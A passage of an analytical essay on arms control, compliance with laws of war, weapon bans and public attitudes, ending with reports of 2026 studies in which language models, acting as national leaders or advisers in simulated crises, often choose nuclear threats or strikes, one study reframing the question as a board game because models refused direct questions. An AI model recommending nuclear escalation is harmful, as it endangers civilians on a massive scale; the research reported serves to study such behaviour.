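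Missile defence makes the inequality worse. A shield that could stop a few dozen warheads would matter much more to China than to Russia. In May 2026 the two governments jointly warned that Golden Dome, the planned American defence system, would have "serious negative consequences for international security", according to the South China Morning Post's *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses clear threat*.

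Retaliation is also less precise among three states than between two. If China exceeded its limit and the United States built more missiles in response, those missiles would threaten Russia too. Russia might then build more, even though it and the United States had both been keeping to their limits.

As a simple first step, Lewis proposes that the presidents of the US, Russia and China each pledge to keep no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, the old New START limit, as long as the other two do the same. All three countries are already below that limit, so none would have to cut anything, and they could count most of the weapons by satellite, without inspectors. Lewis admits that the old counting rules suit China badly, because many of its silos may be empty.

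The cap would allow China to add about 208 missiles and bombers, an increase of more than 40%. It would not limit warheads, so China could put several on each missile and approach parity. This makes the pledge easier for China to accept but less useful to the United States. The cap would still give the build-up an end point and limit one source of the shift in power before the three governments had solved the rest of the problem.

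### Limits that lasted through hostility

Some agreements between the superpowers have survived shifts in power. The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years, through the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Reagan administration's plans for missile defences in space, and the collapse of the Soviet Union. The 1963 test ban is still in force. Breaking Defense's *New START expires* (2026) describes five decades of "nearly continuous" efforts at negotiated restraint before February 2026.

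Lewis and Stein note that the SALT I limits on offensive missiles expired and that the United States never ratified SALT II. Both governments still broadly kept to SALT II's main limits until 1986, through some of the worst years of the Cold War. This record is encouraging for the informal pledges of 2026, although in those years each side could count most of the other's missile launchers by satellite and had a signed text that defined them.

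Hostility restricted what arms control agreements could achieve. *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* (Woolf, 2026) observes that the test ban did little to slow the growth of arsenals and that the treaties of the 1970s capped launchers but not warheads. Large reductions came only when relations improved in the 1980s and after the Cold War.

The theory can explain part of this record. Nuclear war would be so destructive that both sides are much better off at peace, even when their relative strength changes. As long as each side could retaliate after any attack, a few hundred extra missiles changed little. The shifts most likely to destroy a treaty are those that threaten this ability, for example through effective missile defences or AI that could locate submarines.

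The Soviet Union was also a rising power when it signed SALT I in 1972. It had spent the 1960s catching up with the United States, which had stopped adding land-based missiles, and accepted limits only once the two were roughly equal. China may likewise become more willing to negotiate when it has the arsenal it wants. The United States would then have to accept a much larger Chinese force than today's, or offer China enough to stop sooner.

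## Do prohibitions hold when an enemy breaks them?

Either side can abandon a reciprocal limit when the balance of power changes, but a prohibition in humanitarian law is supposed to hold even after the enemy breaks it. In twentieth-century wars, governments that could reply in kind usually did. Some prohibitions survived anyway, though often because the weapon wasn't worth using or the enemy had plenty of it too.

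### The statistical evidence

Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, tested whether treaties change how armies fight. His *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), a draft of his book on the subject, gives the method and fuller results. For the interstate wars from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991, he judged how each state treated each enemy in nine areas, including prisoners, civilians, aerial bombing and poison gas. Each side's conduct counts separately, so French treatment of German prisoners in the First World War is one case and German treatment of French prisoners is another.

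His team scored the severity and frequency of violations, and he sorted the results into four levels. States complied fully in 41% of the 947 cases with usable evidence and committed only minor or infrequent violations in 32%. Serious violations were common in another 21%, and in 6% the state more or less ignored the rules.

Enemies tended to behave alike. Both sides were at the same level in 54% of pairings and more than one level apart in only 7%. These figures suggest a looser link than Lamberth and Scharre described when they cited Morrow for the claim that one side's violations almost always led to violations by the other. Morrow himself writes that reciprocity in the laws of war is "not a tit-for-tat process".

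Two enemies could also behave alike without responding to each other, for example because the whole war was unusually bitter. If each side does respond to the other, a simple comparison exaggerates the effect of either one. To address this, Morrow replaced the enemy's actual conduct with a statistical prediction based on factors that the first side's conduct should not have influenced, and he still found reciprocity. But he scored each war as a whole, so his data cannot show who broke a rule first and who followed.

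In a simple comparison, ratifying a treaty made hardly any difference to compliance. But when both enemies had ratified, each side's conduct followed the other's 28% to 162% more closely than in wars where one or neither had. For rules that commanders can enforce from the top, such as those on gas, bombing, ceasefires and war at sea, both sides complied fully in 57% of pairings if both had ratified and in 37% if neither had.

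Combined compliance was lowest in wars in which only one side had ratified, lower even than when neither had. Each side's conduct was also less closely related to the other's. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a state can improve conduct in a war by binding itself alone, although some of the comparisons included few such wars.

Morrow also looked for states that behaved well while their enemy repeatedly committed serious violations. In most of these cases, the side that behaved well could not have retaliated. North Korea, for instance, had no real means of responding in kind to the bombing of its cities. He found only seven cases of deliberate restraint, all involving the humane treatment of wounded enemies.

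Retaliation tended to stay within one area of the law. If armies regularly answered the killing of prisoners by killing civilians, unusually bad conduct by one side in one area should go with unusually bad conduct by its enemy in another. Morrow tested 28 such links. Five were statistically significant at the 10% level, when chance would produce about three, and two of the five ran opposite to that prediction. He calls this weak evidence of "firewalls" between rules. If he is right, a ban on one weapon can survive a war in which both sides are breaking other rules.

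Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006), in *Covenants Without the Sword*, found no evidence that parties to the Hague or Geneva Conventions intentionally killed fewer civilians than non-parties in interstate wars from 1900 to 2003. The result held for democracies that had joined, for wars in which both sides had joined, and when they excluded either the world wars or military occupations.

Strategy explained more about how many civilians states killed. They killed many more in wars of attrition, campaigns against guerrillas, long wars and wars for expansive aims. Valentino and colleagues concluded that governments kill civilians when they expect it to force an early surrender or cut the enemy's war production.

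The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Morrow found that civilians had the worst protection of any group he studied, and he attributes this to what he calls noise. Any armed soldier can kill a civilian against orders, so an enemy cannot easily tell a crime from a policy, and retaliation starts by mistake. By contrast, soldiers can use gas only if their commanders supply it. Valentino and colleagues studied only the killing of civilians, where Morrow would also expect treaties to have the least effect. They also measured deaths, which range from none to millions, so a moderate effect of a treaty would be hard to detect.

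Researchers still disagree about democracies. Morrow found that democracies complied more with a treaty if they had ratified it, while ratification hardly changed how other governments behaved. Valentino and colleagues found no such difference in civilian deaths.

Appel and Prorok (2018) suggest that enforcement comes from a state's allies and trading partners, where neither earlier study looked. Using interstate wars over the same period as Valentino and colleagues, they found that states killed fewer civilians when their allies and trading partners had ratified treaties against targeting civilians. A government that ignores its own promise may still worry about losing weapons, loans or markets. In the earlier model, that loss would be part of the violation cost.

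### Why ratification is hard to test

A state that never intended to use gas loses nothing by ratifying a ban on it. If states like that join and others stay out, members will use gas less often than non-members even if the treaty has no influence.

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, compares this to a drug trial in which people choose for themselves whether to take the drug. Sick people choose it and healthy people don't, so comparing the two groups afterwards says little about whether it works. Doctors solve this by assigning patients at random, but nobody can assign treaties to states at random.

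Von Stein's own example comes from finance. Countries that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's rules promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions. An earlier study had found them up to 27% less likely to impose such restrictions. But von Stein found that most of the change came before they signed. In roughly the four years before signing, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. Once she allowed for unmeasured reasons for signing, the legal promise seemed to add little.

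Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both select willing states and influence them, so evidence of selection does not rule out influence. The Fund also pressed countries to lift their restrictions before they signed, which makes selection unusually strong in this case. Comparing members with non-members can also understate a treaty's effect because, as Simmons notes, states outside the treaty may adopt its norms.

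German prison camps in the Second World War show how hard it is to separate a treaty's effect from other causes. Chilton's *Gaming the Laws of War* cites Morrow's figures that about 4% of captured soldiers from Western armies died in German camps, compared with 57% of captured Soviet soldiers. Germany and the Western powers had ratified the convention on prisoners, but the Soviet Union had not. Morrow sees the difference in death rates as an effect of joint ratification. But Germany was also fighting a war of racial extermination in the east, and it would probably have starved Soviet prisoners even if the Soviet Union had ratified the convention.

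This kind of evidence will become scarcer. Chilton points out that nearly every state has now joined the Geneva Conventions, leaving hardly any non-members for comparison. The histories of particular weapons are more useful, because documents sometimes record why a government chose not to use them.

### Poison gas

The armies of the First World War used about 124,000 tons of chemical weapons, which caused up to 3% of the war's deaths, according to Scientists for Global Responsibility's *The legacy of chemical weapons, a century on from the ban*. The United Nations' *Disarmament* explains that gas was less efficient than ordinary weapons because a change of wind could blow it back over the army that released it.

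In the Second World War, Britain and Germany both held large stocks of chemical weapons, and neither used them against the other in battle. Germany had invented nerve agents, and its leaders wrongly suspected that the Allies had them too. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider drenching German cities with gas. They advised against it, partly because Germany would respond with gas of its own, and he reluctantly gave way. Moral revulsion can hardly explain German restraint, since the same government was murdering people with gas in extermination camps.

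Italian aircraft began dropping mustard gas on Ethiopian troops in December 1935, although both countries had joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned gas warfare. The Ethiopians had no gas of their own and almost no protection. *Proteste inascoltate* (Carnevale, 2023) describes how the Italian commander, Pietro Badoglio, turned to gas after an Ethiopian counterattack. Ethiopia protested to the League of Nations, but the great powers opposed an impartial inquiry. Italy argued that the protocol did not rule out gas as a reprisal for alleged Ethiopian atrocities. A non-reciprocal rule is meant to prevent countries from using an enemy's conduct as an excuse in this way.

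Japan gives the clearest comparison because its army used gas against one enemy and withheld it from another. *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China* reports that Japanese forces used gas extensively in China. According to a history excerpted in Far Outliers' *Legacies of Japan's Biochemical Warfare* (2005), Emperor Hirohito approved gas for the army in southern China in July 1940, but the army's chief of staff explicitly prohibited it a year later, as Japanese troops moved into southern French Indochina. The historian presumes that Tokyo did not want to use gas against Western powers that could retaliate.

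Later Japanese instructions, from July 1944, are easier to interpret. They told troops around Leyte, in the Philippines, not to use gas without a special order, because the Allies were ready for chemical warfare and Japan should give them no excuse to retaliate. American forces captured the instructions, which Chicago Boyz quotes from a wartime intelligence report.

The Geneva Protocol itself does not explain this pattern. Italy had ratified it and still used gas, while Japan and the United States had not ratified it and did not use gas against each other.

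American conduct late in the war is harder to explain by fear of retaliation. By 1945 Japan could do little to retaliate against American troops, and gas might have saved lives in attacks on caves and bunkers. American planners considered using it, but the United States never did. President Roosevelt detested the weapon and had promised in 1943 not to use it first. But the United States also had to consider its allies, because Japan could still have gassed Chinese civilians and, until May 1945, Germany could have gassed British ones. *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II* argues that American policy reflected the alliance that controlled it.

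Later wars mostly followed the Ethiopian pattern. Iraq used gas against Iran in the 1980s, although both had joined the Geneva Protocol. The Stockholm peace research institute reported at the time that a team sent by the UN Secretary-General had verified one attack (SIPRI, 1984). Iran had little ability to reply in kind for most of the war. It later admitted that it had developed chemical weapons towards the end, but said it had never used them. Some Iranians attribute this restraint to Ayatollah Khomeini's religious objections. If that is right, Iran is one of the best examples of a state obeying the rule after its enemy broke it, though its lack of chemical weapons in the early years also explains much of its restraint.

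In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in rebel-held parts of the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria's government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up its declared stockpile. But it kept using chemical weapons, mostly chlorine, an easily obtained industrial chemical, even though its opponents had no comparable weapon. The United States bombed Syrian targets in 2017 and 2018, and in 2021 the other parties to the convention suspended Syria's voting rights. Outside pressure removed most of Syria's arsenal but did not stop the government from using chemical weapons.

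In Ukraine the violations have been smaller but frequent. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans even riot-control agents, such as tear gas, as a method of warfare. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using them this way, and of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. In three reports between November 2024 and June 2025, OPCW inspectors confirmed that samples Ukraine had collected at the front contained a riot-control agent. They did not say who had used it, because Ukraine's request did not cover that. In July 2025, Dutch and German intelligence services said that Russian use had become widespread. Russia denies this and accuses Ukraine of the same.

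Russia reportedly used the chemicals to drive soldiers out of their trenches so that other weapons could kill them. No one has shown that it used nerve agents in battle. Schelling expected any breach of a simple "no gas" rule to be obvious, but Russia seems to have broken the rule with the mildest chemicals available, and the response has been sanctions and condemnation.

### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons unconditionally, even for retaliation. In the same statement he renounced only the first use of lethal chemical weapons, so the United States kept those weapons in case an enemy used them first.

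The difference had much to do with military value. Germs act slowly, spread unpredictably and may infect the army that releases them. Nixon's advisers thought nuclear weapons were a better deterrent, and they worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, according to Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare*. The parties promised "never in any circumstances" to develop or stockpile biological weapons, but the convention gave nobody the right to inspect laboratories.

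The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and greatly expanded its secret programme after signing. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people and claimed to make vaccines and other civilian products. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. Some of the scientists later said that Soviet officials had never believed Nixon and assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

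The American renunciation of biological weapons did not produce Soviet restraint, and Soviet leaders may not even have thought it sincere. The United States suspected a Soviet violation from about 1980 and had strong evidence by 1990, yet it did not restart its offensive programme. This is probably the best example of a major power keeping a prohibition after learning that its main enemy had broken it. However, the United States gave up little by keeping the prohibition, because it could have answered a biological attack with nuclear weapons.

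### Landmines

Armies had used anti-personnel mines for decades before states agreed to ban them. A 1980 agreement restricted mines without prohibiting them, but it had limited support and poor compliance, according to Project Ploughshares. The 1997 Ottawa Convention, or Mine Ban Treaty, banned them. At its peak it had more than 160 parties, which have destroyed over 55 million mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosives left behind by war fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about nine in 2013. They have risen since, to more than 6,000 in 2024, or about 16 a day.

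The convention also seems to have affected some states that never joined. The United States laid almost no anti-personnel mines after 1991 and stopped producing them. Other non-members changed less. India and Pakistan mined their border during a crisis in 2001–02, Myanmar's army has kept using mines, and Russia has laid enormous numbers in Ukraine since 2022. Some parties have also broken the convention. Yemen admitted that its forces had laid mines in 2011, and Human Rights Watch reported that Ukraine had scattered them around Izium while Russian troops held the city in 2022.

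Around 2021, Project Ploughshares wrote that states had once considered landmines indispensable but now widely rejected them. Four years later, five European governments decided they might need landmines again.

| State | Told the UN it was leaving | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
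| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five countries gave much the same reason for leaving the mine ban treaty: Russia had become more dangerous and used mines itself, and they wanted every available means of slowing an invasion. They promised to keep obeying the rest of humanitarian law. Estonia said at first that it had no plans to make or use mines, but Finnish and Lithuanian officials said in July 2025 that they expected production to begin in 2026. In December Poland announced that it would make mines for its eastern border and might sell some to Ukraine. None of the five countries was at war when it left the treaty.

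The five countries' withdrawals were lawful, but critics objected that a ban written for wartime is worth little if members leave as soon as war looks likely. Russia had never joined the ban, so it had not broken a promise to the five countries. They had accepted the ban knowing that Russia was not bound by it.

Norway also borders Russia, and it stayed in the convention. Its government argued that weakening the ban would make it easier for warring states elsewhere to use mines. But Norway's border with Russia is short and far to the north, so mines would do less for its defence than for Finland's or Lithuania's.

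Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the convention keeps a state bound while it is at war. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawal on 29 June 2025, and in July Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the convention's operation instead. By then it had accepted American anti-personnel mines, which the Biden administration approved in November 2024.

Other parties objected that the convention has no provision for suspension. It bans mines "under any circumstances", allows no reservations, and deals expressly with parties at war. The general law of treaties gives Ukraine little help. The right to suspend a treaty after a material breach does not apply, because Russia is not a party. A state can invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, and the withdrawal clause shows that they clearly foresaw war. If Ukraine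 can suspend the convention because it needs mines, so can any other party that comes under attack.

Ukraine's position is easier to defend morally than legally. It is fighting an invader that mines Ukrainian fields, and uses its own mines mainly to protect its territory. But a prohibition that exempts victims of aggression would exempt almost every government at war, because most say they are defending themselves.

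### Three explanations of restraint

A government may choose not to use a weapon because it fears retaliation, because the weapon is not useful enough, or because its officials have come to think using it is wrong. Each explanation, on its own, predicts different behaviour.

| Explanation | If the enemy cannot reply in kind | If the enemy uses the weapon first | If the weapon becomes more useful |
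|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of reply | Use | Reply in kind | Restraint while the enemy can reply |
| Low military value | Restraint | Restraint | Use |
| Internalised norm | Restraint | Restraint | Restraint |

Peaceful years between well-armed rivals are consistent with all three explanations, so they cannot help us choose between them. Better evidence comes from cases where the enemy cannot retaliate or the weapon suddenly becomes more useful.

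Italy, Japan, Iraq and Syria all used gas against enemies that could not retaliate in kind, which suggests that fear of retaliation deters its use. But these enemies often had few gas masks as well. Low military value could therefore explain part of the same pattern, since gas was less useful against British troops, who had masks, than against Ethiopian soldiers, who did not. The Japanese order of 1944 helps separate the two explanations because it gives retaliation as the reason for restraint.

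By contrast, the United States did not rebuild its biological arsenal when it learned of the Soviet programme, so something besides fear of Soviet retaliation in kind must have restrained it. The weapons' low military value explains this well. A norm against them would also explain it, and American restraint was never tested hard enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

Low military value is the best-supported explanation for restraint on landmines. Finland and Poland destroyed their mines when a Russian invasion seemed unlikely, then left the ban when one seemed possible. This also fits von Stein's warning, because many states may have joined when they did not expect to need mines. The norm still had some effect, since all five countries that left did so openly and waited six months, and Norway stayed.

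Russia has used both chemical weapons and mines against Ukraine. Ukraine suspended the mine ban but did not renounce the chemical weapons ban, and the evidence of chemical use is much stronger against Russia than against Ukraine. Mines are more useful to a defender than tear gas, and Ukraine's allies supplied mines but would probably have punished it for using gas. Either fact could explain why Ukraine treated the bans differently, even if its officials feel the same way about both weapons.

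The strongest evidence for an internalised norm would be a government that chose not to use a useful weapon against an enemy that could not retaliate in kind. The clearest candidates are American restraint with gas in 1945 and with nuclear weapons in Korea and Vietnam, but in each case officials also had to consider allies or other powers. A norm probably contributed to all of these decisions, but no case here shows that a norm alone stopped a government from using a valuable weapon.

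### What carries over to autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons are militarily useful, so low military value will not limit their use. A drone that can find its own target keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link, and one soldier can launch many of them. Dasdan (2026) notes in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that Russia and Ukraine rapidly increased their production and use of drones while diplomats were still discussing how to govern such weapons. Human pilots steered most of those drones, but the same pressure applies to autonomous ones. Dasdan also compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in eight respects and judges, qualitatively, that AI is harder to limit in most of them.

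Fear of retaliation is therefore the explanation most likely to carry over to AI weapons, but only for some uses. Posner observes in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy* that a state has reason to break a rule if it gains from doing so even when the enemy breaks it too. Britain and Germany would probably both have suffered from a gas war, but Finland can gain from mining its border even if Russia also lays mines. Autonomous weapons at the front may resemble mines in this respect, particularly for a small army short of soldiers, and threatening to retaliate in kind would do little to deter such an army. The threat should work better against uses that both governments dread, such as releasing swarms over each other's cities.

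Morrow's findings about noise also suggest that a rule against weapons choosing their own targets would hold better for large systems that only senior commanders can release than for small drones. If a drone's crew can switch it to choosing its own targets, some crews will do so against orders, just as some soldiers kill prisoners. The enemy will not know whether the violation was policy, and will probably assume it was. A violation with a large system would more clearly be a government's decision, as it usually is with gas.

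A norm against machines that target people could still discourage governments from using them, especially governments that depend on others for weapons and money. If Appel and Prorok are right, it may matter less whether a country at war has signed a ban than whether its suppliers have. But suppliers can change their minds, as the United States did when it decided to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine after refusing to export them for more than 30 years.

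## Do people and AI models treat these limits as absolute?

Officials in the historical cases usually had several reasons for restraint, and experiments can remove some of those reasons. In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly assigned groups of people the same story with one detail changed, such as how well a weapon works or whether an enemy has it. If people treat a limit as absolute, the change should barely affect their answers.

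### Public support for nuclear strikes

*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in a laboratory in Syria. The United States could attack the laboratory with conventional or nuclear weapons, and either strike would kill about the same number of civilians. When both had a 90% chance of success, about 19% of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. That share rose to 39% when the conventional strike had a 70% chance of success, and to 51% when it had a 45% chance.

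Many respondents therefore seem to have avoided nuclear weapons only when conventional ones were equally effective. Those who opposed a nuclear strike mostly feared that it would set a precedent for other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. Their reasoning is close to Keohane's diffuse reciprocity, because they wanted their country to hold back in the hope that others would too.

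Polls about Hiroshima had suggested that a stronger taboo was developing. American support for Truman's decision to drop the bombs fell from 85% just after the war to 45% by 2015, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*. Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, tested this by giving Americans a modern version of Truman's choice. As War on the Rocks describes the scenario, Iran has started a war that has killed more than 10,000 American service members. The president can invade, which would probably kill another 20,000 American troops, or try to end the war by bombing a major Iranian city.

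About 56% of respondents preferred a nuclear strike to the invasion when the strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and 48% still preferred it when it would kill two million. About 59% said they would approve if the president ordered the strike, at either death toll.

More respondents, 67%, preferred a conventional attack that killed 100,000 civilians to the invasion. The 11-point difference suggests some aversion specific to nuclear weapons, but much less than a taboo would imply. Respondents also showed little sign of treating the killing of civilians as forbidden in itself, whereas Finnis, Boyle and Grisez thought nobody should ever break the rule against it.

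Many people outside the United States also support nuclear strikes. Dill, Sagan and Valentino found substantial support in Britain, France and Israel in 2022. Schwartz (2024) tested a prediction in NSC-68, a 1950 American policy document, that foreign publics would object to American nuclear use more than Americans would. He gave people in the United States and India scenarios that varied which country launched the attack. He reported in Lawfare that support was no lower when an ally or partner used nuclear weapons than when the respondent's own government did. Between 37% and 54% of respondents supported nuclear use by a foreign country. If allied publics react this way, breaking the norm may damage a government's reputation less than its leaders expect.

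Neither Schwartz's targets nor Iran in the earlier study had nuclear weapons. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* reports that one author of the Iran study warned against applying its results directly to North Korea, which could retaliate against South Korea, Japan and American troops in the region.

### Evidence of stronger aversion

The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the Iran study with small changes to the questions. Support for the strike "dropped dramatically" when they altered the format, and especially when they prompted people to think about whether attacking civilians was ethical or legal, according to an Iran Daily article about the replication. In a real crisis, lawyers, religious leaders and opposition politicians would probably raise those questions, but supporters of a strike would also make their case. This experiment doesn't show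 which side would persuade more people.

Sagan and Valentino published a study in March 2025 that tested how Americans respond to conflicting arguments about nuclear use. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* reports that attitudes can shift with the arguments people see in the press. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes experiments since 2019 that used variations of the Iran scenario and examined the effects of political identity, gender and a tendency to favour punishment. It concludes that "there is no general human approach to nuclear weapons in war". If so, we can infer little from a survey average about what a particular president would do.

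People with experience of government may be more cautious than the public. Reid Pauly's 2018 study of American war games from the Cold War found that the officials and experts who played them were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against countries that had none. War game players spend hours or days discussing the consequences with colleagues, while someone answering a survey may spend a few minutes, though neither is making decisions in a real war.

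The surveys also simplify the choice by telling respondents how many people each option will kill, whereas Truman's advisers had to guess. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the scenarios lack "real political stakes and context". *Nuclear Shibboleths* argues that this research also has theoretical problems that make it harder to understand why states have not used nuclear weapons. A norm among governments could survive even if many voters did not share it, as long as allies and officials still enforced it. The surveys are better evidence that a president could win public support for using nuclear weapons than that a president would want to use them.

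### Autonomous weapons and adversaries that have them

Carpenter had earlier surveyed Americans about autonomous weapons and found that about 55% opposed them and 26% supported them. *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) reported that military personnel, veterans and their families were more opposed than the general public, and that active-duty troops were the most opposed. Campaigners for a ban cited public opposition because the Martens Clause, an old provision in the laws of war, appeals to the public conscience where no treaty applies.

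The political scientist Michael Horowitz built on Carpenter's survey with two experiments. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), he agreed that she had shown widespread opposition but wanted to know whether it depended on context. He varied whether the weapons would protect American troops and whether other countries or armed groups were developing them. Both conditions made people significantly more supportive. He later said that once adversaries were developing and deploying the technology, "all of a sudden those morals qualms go away", according to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

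A 2018 Brookings Institution survey of about 2,000 American internet users indicates roughly how large this effect is, although its questions were about AI for warfare in general.

| Should the United States develop AI for warfare? | Yes | No | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of adversaries | 30% | 39% | 32% |
| If adversaries are already developing it | 45% | 25% | 30% |

Opposition fell by 14 percentage points, or more than a third. In the arms-race game, people who changed their minds have a violation cost between 2 and 4, which is enough to keep them from arming first but not from arming in response to a rival. The 25% who stayed opposed may have a cost above 4. But people answered both questions in the same survey, so some may have noticed the contrast and adjusted their second answer to fit it. A country could also develop a weapon to deter its rivals without intending to use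 it first.

Carpenter disputed Horowitz's method in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016). The disagreement matters because an experiment can show that people will give up a principle under pressure without showing that they were wrong to hold it. Someone might think torture is wrong and still approve of it after hearing a frightening story about a hidden bomb. Their initial opinion may be more relevant to a legal argument about conscience, but Horowitz's question is more useful for predicting what voters will tolerate once a rival deploys autonomous weapons.

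Accuracy changes opinions too. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested how Americans responded to three concerns: that autonomous weapons might cause accidents, that nobody would be responsible for them, and that killing by machine violates human dignity. Most respondents initially preferred a weapon under human control, but a substantial share switched to the autonomous one when it made fewer mistakes in identifying targets, so their objection was at least partly about error. Owuamanam and Brand object to autonomous weapons however accurate they are, so they cannot assume that everyone who opposes "killer robots" in a poll agrees with them.

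### Language models in nuclear crises

According to Fujimoto and Benz, better reasoning did not reduce the risk of catastrophic actions in Xu's earlier tests of language models in simulated conflicts. Three studies from 2026 examine what makes newer models cross the nuclear threshold.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models played 21 games in total, and each model played one of its games against a copy of itself.

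Payne reports that 95% of the games involved tactical nuclear use.

| | Crossed the tactical-use threshold | Threatened strategic strikes or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The first column may overstate actual use. Payne ranked the threat of a strategic strike above the use of tactical weapons, so a model that jumped straight to that threat would seem to count as crossing the lower threshold without firing anything. Only one of the three moves to all-out war was deliberate, and Gemini made it. The other two happened when the simulation replaced GPT-5.2's action with a more severe one, as it sometimes did to represent technical failures or unauthorised acts.

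Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to cross the tactical threshold. It did so in one of six appearances without a deadline (17%) and in all eight with one, counting both sides when it played itself. If deadlines made no difference and the appearances were independent, the chance of nine crossings falling this unevenly would be about 0.3%. But the games with deadlines also used different stories, including threats to a regime's survival and fears of a first strike, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

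No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. Payne finds this puzzling, but the rules of his games explain part of it. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough gain won the game. The prompt for one rising power also included the warning that its opportunity "may not come again", which encouraged the preventive reasoning that Fearon described. The games are therefore strong evidence that these models will use nuclear threats and weapons when a scenario rewards them for winning, but weaker evidence about what they would recommend to a government that cared more about avoiding war.

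### When the enemy cannot retaliate

The leaders in Payne's study had to fear nuclear retaliation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) removed that fear by giving only one of two fictional countries nuclear weapons. Nine models advised the armed country on the last move of a board game in which launching a nuclear strike guaranteed victory. Touchent presented the scenario as a game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. The prompt did not mention civilians or morality.

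He varied whether the armed country was losing, level or already certain to win, and ran each version 30 times in each of four languages. The table gives launch rates for five of the models.

| | Losing: English / Japanese | Level: English / Japanese | Winning: English / Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
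| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% / 0% | 33% / 0% | 7% / 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

In the English runs, Opus never launched when it was level or winning, but it launched in 90% of runs when nothing else could prevent defeat. Like many of the Americans in *Atomic Aversion*, it held back only when it had an alternative. GPT-5.2 launched in every English run, even when it had already won. The four models not shown also launched in most runs in every language.

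Touchent then told Sonnet which language to reason in. With an English prompt in the winning scenario, it launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. It had launched in 40% of runs without the instruction, so the instruction itself had a large effect. When Sonnet reasoned in Japanese, it often brought up the moral harm of killing millions of people, although the prompt contained nothing about it.

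A model that treated nuclear use as absolutely forbidden would not change its answer with the language. But a board game with no people in it may not evoke the same norms as a real war, and a person might also sacrifice an imaginary city to win a game.

### Why the same model gives different answers

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a different method and found far less nuclear use. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half on escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Eight models together answered about 380,000 questions. In escalation scenarios, the models could choose no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

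Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Models chose nuclear threats much more often, in 8% to 22% of these answers depending on the model. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that such differences may reflect real strategy, since some countries, such as Pakistan, openly threaten early nuclear use.

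Adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM. It had no significant effect on the other five models.

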